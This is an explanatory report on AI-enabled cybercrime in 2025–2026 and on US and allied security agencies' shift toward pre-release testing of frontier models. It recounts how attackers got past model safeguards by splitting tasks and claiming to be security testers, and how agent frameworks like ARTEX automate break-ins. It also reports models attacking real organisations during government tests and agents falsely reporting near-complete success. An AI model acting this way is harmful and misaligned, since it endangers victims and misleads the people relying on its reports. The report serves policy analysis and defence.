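# Has AI-enabled cybercrime changed how national security agencies govern frontier AI?

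## What counts as AI-enabled cybercrime, and how governments test AI models

AI-enabled cybercrime is computer crime for gain in which an artificial intelligence model does or speeds up part of the work. The model may write malicious software, draft an email that fools an employee, or carry out much of a break-in itself. In 2026, as reports of such crime accumulated, governments changed how they deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States set up a scheme to test these models' hacking abilities before release, and officials from five allied countries issued a joint warning about the models. The extent of the crime is disputed, as is whether it led to the policy changes.

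The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review published in February, cites strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers use AI in their operations, but the evidence does not establish whether AI has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. Experts also disagree about how alarmed to be. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect near-term advances to favour attackers (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that other experts think familiar security controls and policy choices can largely contain the danger.

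The reasons for the policy change are just as unsettled, and there are at least two possible causes besides crime. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding serious flaws in software. That concern is about what a model could do, and it would exist even if no criminal had ever used one. Another possible cause is that "rogue agents" had breached companies weeks before the White House completed its testing scheme in August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

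### The stages of a break-in

Most break-ins go through the same stages, which security specialists call the kill chain or attack chain. The intruder first looks for targets, for example by scanning the internet for machines that run outdated software. The intruder can then get in by using a stolen password, tricking an employee with a fake message (phishing), or exploiting a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended.

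An intruder usually starts on one ordinary computer with few rights and has to gain wider access by collecting more passwords, acquiring administrator rights and moving from machine to machine (lateral movement). In many company networks, the main target is the server that controls who can log in to what. From there, the intruder can copy data out of the network. A criminal who wants a ransom then encrypts the victim's files, or threatens to publish the stolen ones, and demands money. Spies take most of the same steps but have strong reasons to avoid extortion.

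Criminals have mostly used AI early in this sequence. Three Anthropic researchers, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account holder's requests to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. About 560 had used the company's Claude models to develop malware, and only 54 had used them for lateral movement. The balance shifted somewhat over the year, as requests for help finding valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%. The study covers only customers whom one company caught and could describe in detail, so the proportions may differ among criminals who use other models.

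### Advice and action

A model can help a criminal as an adviser or as an agent. As an adviser, it answers questions or writes code, and a person reads the answer or runs the code, then decides what to ask next. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. It runs the commands itself, reads the results and chooses what to do next.

The clearest early example is an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. State-sponsored hackers connected Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to standard tools for probing networks, and used it "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator", as Guru and colleagues put it. The hackers used 30 techniques, and dozens of account holders whom the researchers rated a medium risk each used about as many. The operation stood out because the software around the model let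 it link one stage to the next. The number of techniques has also become a poor guide to an actor's skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

When AI only gives advice, a person still has to take every step, so the number of attacks depends on how many people have the time and ability to make them. Agents loosen that limit because they can take steps themselves. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world, because models issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. That finding is ten months old, and models have improved quickly since. By November, the Government Accountability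 Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, listed agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input among the emerging trends in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The US cyber defence agency CISA now uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for software, such as ARTEX, that directs agents through a break-in.

### Crime, espionage and accidents

News reports often group three kinds of incident together. Cybercrime, as the term is used here, is committed for gain. State espionage uses many of the same methods to collect secrets or prepare for conflict. In the third kind, an AI company's model breaks into someone's system without anyone having planned it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the British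 government's AI Security Institute.

These cases are hard to sort. The 832 banned accounts, for instance, include the espionage operation of November 2025, so the total is not a count of criminals. Some state hackers also steal money. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Police can pursue a gang, but a model that gets out of a test environment calls for better containment. A government that tightened its rules after such an accident might appear, from the dates alone, to be responding to crime.

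### Who does what

The table lists seven bodies that recur in this report and gives each one's role, if any, in the American testing scheme. The scheme is based on a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of War | Collects signals intelligence and protects secret networks. Its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to come under the testing scheme. |
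| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks, issues binding directives to civilian agencies and warns companies. Helps to design the scheme. |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | US Department of Justice | Investigates computer crime. The order names no part for it in testing. |
| Director of National Intelligence | Head of the US intelligence agencies | Coordinates those agencies, and since October 2026 leads a federal task force on AI. |
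| CAISI, now CAISSI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US Department of Commerce | Tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Tests frontier models and researches their risks. |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Advises organisations on defence and helps to manage serious attacks. |

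CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became what NIST calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its own evaluations are unclassified and concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The NSA does the classified work, although Cybersecurity Dive described a task force at the centre through which officials from across the government could also test models in classified settings.

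The newest name for AI is "Super Intelligence", or SI, which President Trump ordered all executive agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That definition covers even an email spam filter, whereas AI developers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical mind that surpasses the best human ones. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms in use at several departments, sometimes on the same page. An "SI-enabled" attack therefore means an AI-enabled attack, however capable the AI is. The term has the same broad meaning in the name of the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the Director of National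 Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

### How a pre-deployment test works

In a pre-deployment test, a developer gives government staff access to a model before the public can use it. The testers give it tasks that resemble parts of an attack, usually with tools that let it act as an agent, and record how far it gets. They can then tell the developer what they found, and the developer can strengthen its safeguards, which are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect and block misuse.

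*The Offensive Frontier AI as the Attacker* (2026), published by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, describes a test design that gives an idea of the tasks. One half measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real software without seeing the source code. In the easy version, testers plant the flaws in a small stretch of code, while in the hard version the model must find unknown flaws in a large stretch. The other half puts the model in a live company-style network, once with a working password and once without, and counts how many of seven stages it completes, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The overall score is the average of the two halves, so a model that is excellent at finding flaws but poor at working inside a network may score the same as one that is mediocre at both.

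Other tests measure "uplift", the difference a model makes to what people can do. Testers give one group the model and another group only the usual resources, such as the internet, and compare the results. This comes closer to measuring whether AI makes criminals more dangerous, but it needs human volunteers and takes longer. NIST is accepting comments on a draft guide to such studies until February 2027.

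GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for, saying, "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." Tests can overstate a model's abilities if the questions were in its training data, or understate them if the testers did not equip the model as a determined attacker would. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown.

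The American scheme is voluntary at every stage. A company may choose not to ask whether its model qualifies, may refuse access, and may release the model whatever the testers find. If it takes part, it gives the government up to 30 days with the model before other "trusted partners" receive it. Under the Federal Register text, the scheme cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a gap in the scheme, since a major developer might decline to take part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, puts less weight on the scheme being voluntary than on what the government was building, such as classified benchmarks and a review period before release.

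Government testers need a developer's consent only before a model is released. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its files and run it, including government testers. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. By then criminals could download it too, and Z.ai could neither monitor them nor withdraw the copies they had downloaded.

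### Three links between crime and policy

AI-enabled cybercrime has changed how security agencies govern frontier models only if the crime has grown, AI caused the growth, and the growth caused the change in governance.

Growth in AI-enabled cybercrime is hard to establish because investigators count only what they detect. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the banned account holders they studied a medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the share of banned accounts is weak evidence of the number of crimes. The figures can also understate criminal use, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

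Even if cybercrime increased, attackers may have used AI without AI causing the increase. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. AI probably made the attack wider, but it did not create these weaknesses, and a more patient attacker could have exploited them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI's contribution to the increase in data theft and ransomware between 2024 and 2025 was limited and probably secondary to other factors, though it acknowledged that some attackers would have been unlikely to act without AI.

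Showing that crime changed policy calls for a different kind of evidence: the reasons officials gave at the time, what happened just before they acted, and whether the measure suits the problem. Testing new models before release suits a fear of what the next model will be able to do. It suits existing crime less well, since criminals can keep using models that are already out. Officials also act on what they believe, so a government convinced that AI was driving a crime wave might change its policy even if the crime wave had other causes.

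### Four degrees of change

A change in how agencies govern frontier AI could be anything from a press release to a veto, so this section distinguishes four degrees of change. The mildest is issuing more warnings. On 22 June 2026, officials of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI was about to greatly strengthen offensive hacking, as Reuters reported in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). They added that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly quoted them in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Such warnings ask potential victims to act but place no new restrictions on AI developers.

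A further step is more voluntary testing, which includes CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and the scheme of August 2026. Agencies learn more this way and may influence developers, but they cannot compel them.

Reporting duties limit a developer's choices. The developer might have to tell the government about a dangerous ability, a serious incident or misuse by criminals, but it could still decide when to release its models. In the United States, binding rules on frontier models have so far come mainly from state legislatures, which are not national security agencies. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) names New York and California among the states that have passed such rules.

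The strongest degree of government involvement is compulsory testing or power over release. A law can require testing without giving the government a veto, but the power to delay or block a release gives it leverage over the developer that no agreement provides. Bills before Congress would make some testing compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service suggested in July 2026 that members consider whether the voluntary approach was still enough. It also mentioned that the administration had, outside the voluntary scheme, required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

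## Investigated attacks from 2025 to mid-2026

Most of the public evidence about AI-enabled attacks before autumn 2026 comes from companies that sell AI models, cloud computing or security software. Their investigators could read an attacker's requests to a model, or the files on an attacker's computer, so their case reports show in some detail how people and models divided the work.

### Extortion and espionage with a coding agent

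In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Anthropic's Claude Code to steal data from organisations and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, reports that the attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through victims' networks. When security software caught one of its tools, the agent suggested ways to disguise the next version. It then analysed stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay, and wrote ransom notes tailored to each one. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

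The criminal gave the agent a standing file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. How much else the criminal did is less clear, because Anthropic gave two accounts. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months after its first report, Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that people in the earlier operation had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Outsiders could check little of either account, because Anthropic did not name the victims, printed simulated ransom notes, and listed demands but no payments.

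Anthropic was contrasting the extortion with the state espionage campaign, which had needed much less human direction. It had detected that campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

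The hackers had written software that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Human operators picked the targets and had to approve the first use of an exploit, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

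Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. Those requests would not show how long the hackers had spent building their software. Klein called building it the hardest part of the operation in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because they sometimes included passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

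Outside experts disputed how much of this was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the hackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing products could detect. He also criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise an attack. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had stepped in. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested they wanted to be seen. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented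 automated attacks*.

Most of this criticism concerns how novel and effective the campaign was, not whether Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic owns the logs that could confirm or refute that figure.

### Wide reach with little skill

Investigators got a better view of an attack in early 2026 because a Russian-speaking attacker left attack plans, victims' details and program code unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. Amazon's security team found the server, and *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes what was on it. Between 11 January and 18 February the attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which stand between an organisation's network and the internet, in over 55 countries. The firewalls' login pages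 were open to the internet, and the attacker tried commonly reused passwords on those that asked for no second proof of identity. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw to get in.

The attacker used AI mostly for programming and planning. At least two commercial models wrote scanning tools, sorted stolen settings and produced step-by-step plans. In one case the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into more machines. The attacker took over the central login systems of several organisations and targeted their backups, which a ransomware gang would want to destroy before encrypting files. AWS regarded this as possible preparation for ransomware but reported no encryption or ransom demand.

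The attacker recorded repeated failures in their notes. Where victims had updated their software or closed unneeded connections, the AI-written plans stopped working and the attacker could not fix them. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's skill as low to medium and noted that they tended to move on to easier targets. AI helped the attacker reach a very large number of organisations, but it was little help against those that had taken ordinary precautions. The investigators also published two of the attacker's server addresses and the dates they were used, so that other organisations could search their own records for them.

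Another criminal used AI agents to prepare attacks. The security company Sophos noticed when an unfamiliar computer registered under a customer's account and set off alerts. The computer held a lab for testing malware against detection products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. The agents had instructions to read articles by security researchers, pick out techniques, reproduce them in the lab and report the results. The project produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 ways to avoid detection.

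At first the agents reported frequent failures. After several rounds of changes they reported almost complete success, but the test records did not necessarily support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. An operator who believed these reports might have overestimated what the agents had achieved, as could have happened in the espionage campaign. Sophos concluded that people had driven the work and used AI to speed it up. One component that resembled an AI agent only chose from a fixed list of actions. Sophos linked the project to known ransomware and data theft but named no victims of the laboratory's software.

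### Limited and failed uses

Other investigators found that criminals gained less from AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop software for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the criminals asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources. Most of the attackers it caught were adding AI to their existing routines.

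That finding is compatible with the more alarming cases, because the attacker who broke into the firewalls also used well-known methods and gained mainly in speed and scale. OpenAI also could not verify what its banned customers did outside ChatGPT, so it could not tell how much damage the finished software caused.

In 2026, Google discovered that several criminal groups were planning to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. The group did not think the model was Google's own, Gemini. Its evidence was the attack code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory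 comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

The mass attack may never have happened. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that Google alerted the software's maker, which issued a fix, and that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with the exploit. Google's analysts had already warned, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), that attackers were using malware that called an AI model while it ran. Six months later, they said that many efforts to disguise malicious code with AI were still experimental. Attackers most often used AI as other people do, to research subjects and solve technical problems.

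### Changes in autonomy, skill and victims

By mid-2026, AI agents were doing much more of the work in the cases that Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and in most of its cyber cases AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Some of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let a user stay signed in without a password. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

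People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More AI autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic noted that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Running an attack with AI agents appears to take less skill than it did, partly because the supporting software has become easier to get. The espionage group of 2025 had to build its own. By 2026 anyone could download frameworks that did much of the same job, and several attackers in Anthropic's report used them. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to AI models, went after 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14. The activist's motive was political, so this was not cybercrime for gain, but the case shows what one person could do with the same tools.

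Low skill still limited some attackers, including the one who targeted the firewalls. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

Whether the number of victims rose is harder to judge, because the investigators counted different things.

| Case | Aim | Reported reach | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, Anthropic, August 2025 | Money | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Set the methods and directed the operation |
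| Espionage, Anthropic, November 2025 | State intelligence | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached | Built the software, chose targets, approved major steps |
| Firewall break-ins, AWS, February 2026 | Probably money | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Ran the tools and followed AI-written plans |
| Malware laboratory, Sophos, June 2026 | Linked to ransomware and data theft | No victims named | Directed and reviewed the tests |
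| ShinyHunters affiliate, Anthropic, September 2026 | Money | Data of about 200 customers of one software provider | Little of the technical work |

Some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls, so fewer than 600 organisations were involved. The 200 customers lost data through a single break-in at their supplier, which could have exposed them whether or not the intruder used AI. The table therefore cannot show a rate of growth, but it shows that small groups could handle many victims at once.

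The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or on Claude Mythos, the model whose abilities had reportedly prompted the White House to reconsider its approach. As far as Anthropic could see, the criminal cases were largely separate from the alarm about Mythos.

### The limits of company case reports

A developer can see only what happens on its own models. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2025 but still thought its cases probably reflected how attackers used frontier models in general. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers often combine models. The attacker who targeted the firewalls did this. When attackers combine models, each developer may see only a few ordinary-looking requests.

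Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. The company's broader study of banned accounts supports that description. Guru and colleagues found that few of the account holders had used Claude to move between machines inside a network, although the famous cases make such use look normal.

Commercial interests may also affect what companies choose to report. An AI developer can use a report of an impressive attack to advertise how capable its model is, or a report of refused requests to advertise its safeguards. Security companies have products to sell to worried readers. This is a reason to value evidence from more than one source, though it doesn't make the reports false.

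In July 2026 Microsoft described how hackers were stealing data and spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later traced the method to a Russian espionage group using Claude. OpenAI matched some of its banned accounts to Chinese-language hackers whom two security companies had already described. In at least one case, the hackers had reportedly used the same email address to open a ChatGPT account and to send fake messages to victims. Such matches are good evidence that the attacks took place. They are less useful for judging how much AI contributed, because companies other than the AI developer usually see the attack but not the conversation with the model.

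Case reports also don't include the total number of attacks, so even an accurate report cannot show how common attacks involving AI are. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for tracking how AI-enabled hacking abilities develop. A case report also cannot establish what the same attacker would have managed without AI. Klein's figure of ten people for the espionage campaign is an informed estimate of that difference, but nobody measured it.

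### How the Government Accountability Office used the cases

In November 2026, the summary page of GAO's assessment for Congress, *AI and Cybersecurity*, used the firewall break-ins and the malware laboratory as its examples of AI-assisted attacks. GAO reviewed research, interviewed officials and specialists, and held a meeting of experts over several days. For these two attacks, however, it relied on the companies' investigations, which it cited as "industry reporting", so its account does not independently confirm them.

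GAO's summaries make the attack look smaller than Amazon reported and the laboratory look more autonomous than Sophos found. GAO wrote that the attacker had compromised "several devices", while Amazon had counted more than 600. It also referred to passwords stolen in past incidents, while Amazon had referred to commonly reused ones. For the laboratory, GAO listed the agents' assignments but left out that people had driven the work and that the records did not clearly support the agents' claims of success.

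GAO's main conclusion, that AI can magnify the reach and impact of traditional attacks, fits both cases well. GAO offered policymakers 16 options, including sharing more information about threats, applying basic security practices more widely, training staff and controlling the AI tools that defenders use. One option is to expand environments for testing AI, but none would require developers to submit frontier models to the government before release. The assessment came three months after the White House completed its voluntary testing scheme, so it could not have prompted the scheme.

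## The ARTEX attacks and the US agency alerts of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, criminals and state hackers used free software to automate much of a break-in with AI agents, and US agencies began publishing alerts about these attacks. The best-known of these programs is ARTEX. Before these alerts, most public evidence about AI-enabled attacks had come from companies. Some alerts drew on attacks the agencies had handled themselves, but the alerts were short and gave few numbers, so security firms and reporters still supplied most of the detail.

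### How ARTEX works and how it spread

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user types a goal in plain language, and ARTEX divides it into tasks for several specialised agents. These agents send commands to the target and use the results to choose the next step. Together they can carry out an attack from the first search for weaknesses to the copying of data, and the user may have little to do after setting the goal. Nothing in the software prevents someone from attacking a system without its owner's permission.

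ARTEX has no AI model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, users connect it to an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, or the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The model does the reasoning, while ARTEX divides up the work and keeps the attack going.

A developer with the username Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The FBI dates the release to July, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August and names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Within ten weeks an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project. Attackers were using it by August at the latest.

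Li withdrew the code on 8 October. In a statement on GitHub, Li wrote that ARTEX was meant for learning, for research and for companies to test their own systems, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and announced an end to public releases. However, the FBI found modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, still in circulation.

Security firms have tried to measure ARTEX's spread by scanning the internet for consoles, the control pages from which a user directs the agents. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November, reported that 2,557 systems had hosted the software and that 1,608 of them were live and open to the public. A month later, researchers had found 8,427 exposed consoles, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Of these, 7,596 had first appeared after Li withdrew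 the code, so the withdrawal did not stop people from installing ARTEX.

These counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers. The researchers counted the 8,427 consoles by internet address, and a single console may use several addresses over time. Some consoles may belong to specialists who test systems legally. A scan also misses any console behind a firewall, so the FBI thought the true number was probably much higher than the number exposed.

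### Attacks for money

The clearest case of AI-enabled cybercrime in the FBI's November alert is a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says the attackers wanted money. They took personal information about roughly 67,000 people, a figure that does not measure any financial losses. Attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, and Greig describes the attacks as national scandals in both countries. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied any knowledge of the incidents.

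Amazon found that several groups with links to China were using ARTEX to steal the credentials that customers use to pay for AI models. The groups then ran their own agents on the stolen accounts to look for more credentials, so the victims paid for the next round of theft. In another campaign, attackers used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon's report treats these campaigns as cybercrime, so a group's link to China does not by itself make its work espionage.

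ARTEX agents mostly get in through familiar weaknesses. The FBI's list includes website flaws, weak administrator passwords and stolen logins. It considers the agents especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services that nobody has switched off. A large organisation may have hundreds of these, and a human intruder would need a lot of patience to try them all.

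The agents do less well against ordinary defences. In activity that the FBI examined, they tried to reach the servers that control logins across a company's network, but security software on the victims' machines blocked them. Their many rapid attempts also set off alarms. Joe Lin, chief executive of the offensive cyber firm Twenty, described this as trading stealth and depth for speed. The FBI is concerned that an attack may be over before anyone responds to the alarm.

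There is fairly wide agreement that frameworks like ARTEX lower the skill an attacker needs. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that the software connects the stages of an attack, so the attacker no longer has to know what to do after each one. Check Point's researchers looked inside attackers' consoles and found that people often set an objective and left the agents to pursue it. This is better evidence than most investigators get, although attackers who leave their consoles exposed may not be typical.

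### The ConnectWise attack

In October 2026, attackers broke into customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940. Microsoft based the attribution on a match between internet addresses published by ConnectWise and addresses from its own investigations. If the attribution is right, the attack was state espionage rather than cybercrime.

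The group had just failed with a simpler method, password guessing. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that over four days ending on 14 October, the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and made more than 151,000 failed attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute. Nearly all of them ran into lockouts, a standard precaution that blocks an account after too many wrong passwords.

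The next day the group targeted ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which protects customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Because customers had given the service wide access to their systems, the attackers could use its stolen credentials to try to enter many organisations. At some customers, the agents explored the system, added their own credentials so that they could return, and changed accounts with administrator rights. ConnectWise suspended the service and disabled seven of the identities its applications used to log in, according to The Hacker News' *ConnectWise Suspends Cloud Backup After Attackers Compromise Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). It began to restore the service on 21 October.

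Storm-0940 tried to sign in to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, the separate areas that customers have within the service, but nobody has published how many it entered. In its November alert, the FBI wrote that the compromise had "enabled access" to these tenants. Microsoft made the narrower claim that the group had used ARTEX to "reach" them with sign-in attempts. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* both interpret Microsoft's finding as attempted sign-ins. Microsoft also cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean that the group had seen or stolen any data.

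The reported speed has a similar problem. Microsoft said the group reached the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, but Kapko gives that rate as the peak of the failed password guessing a few days earlier. The figure may therefore describe a failed attack on eight organisations.

It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. The security company Huntress had its own records of the attack. Its report *AI, Scripts, Operator* calls them consistent with Microsoft's account and describes a person steering scripted tools. Hackers have long used ordinary scripts to guess passwords, and an AI model adds little to that. It might add more at the next stage, when the attacker is inside an unfamiliar system and has to decide what is worth taking. Microsoft's evidence that agents explored customers' systems and changed accounts is therefore better evidence of the AI's contribution than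 the number of sign-ins.

Besides the ConnectWise attacks, Storm-0940 had used ARTEX since September against hundreds of organisations in government, defence, finance, energy and other fields. Most of these attempts failed, but Microsoft found that the group had quickly gained lasting privileged access at many organisations (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). A low success rate can still produce many victims if each attempt takes little effort.

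### Other frameworks and other state hackers

More Chinese state-aligned groups began using ARTEX in November. Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, known for breaking into American telephone companies, as one of them. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told *The New York Times* that China's security services are often among the first to use a better tool.

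Amazon reported in late November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn, a rival framework to ARTEX, to break into several universities in Asia. Google found Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Google's analysts considered Cairn good at reaching an attacker's objective from little more than the target's internet address.

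The hackers in Amazon's case may have used Cairn to discover a zero-day, which would set the case apart from most of the others, but this remains an allegation. Updates and good passwords offer much less protection against unknown flaws than against the old weaknesses that ARTEX typically exploits. However, the other known attacks with these frameworks give little sign that finding new flaws has become routine.

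### What the agencies confirmed

The FBI's alert of 13 November relied heavily on companies' published research. Its most repeated finding is that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (control of accounts with special rights) in under three hours. Microsoft had reported the same thing about Storm-0940 three weeks earlier. The FBI cites one source for both this figure and the ConnectWise figure, so the three-hour figure probably comes from Microsoft rather than from a separate measurement. It is also a measure of the quickest intrusions, not of typical ones.

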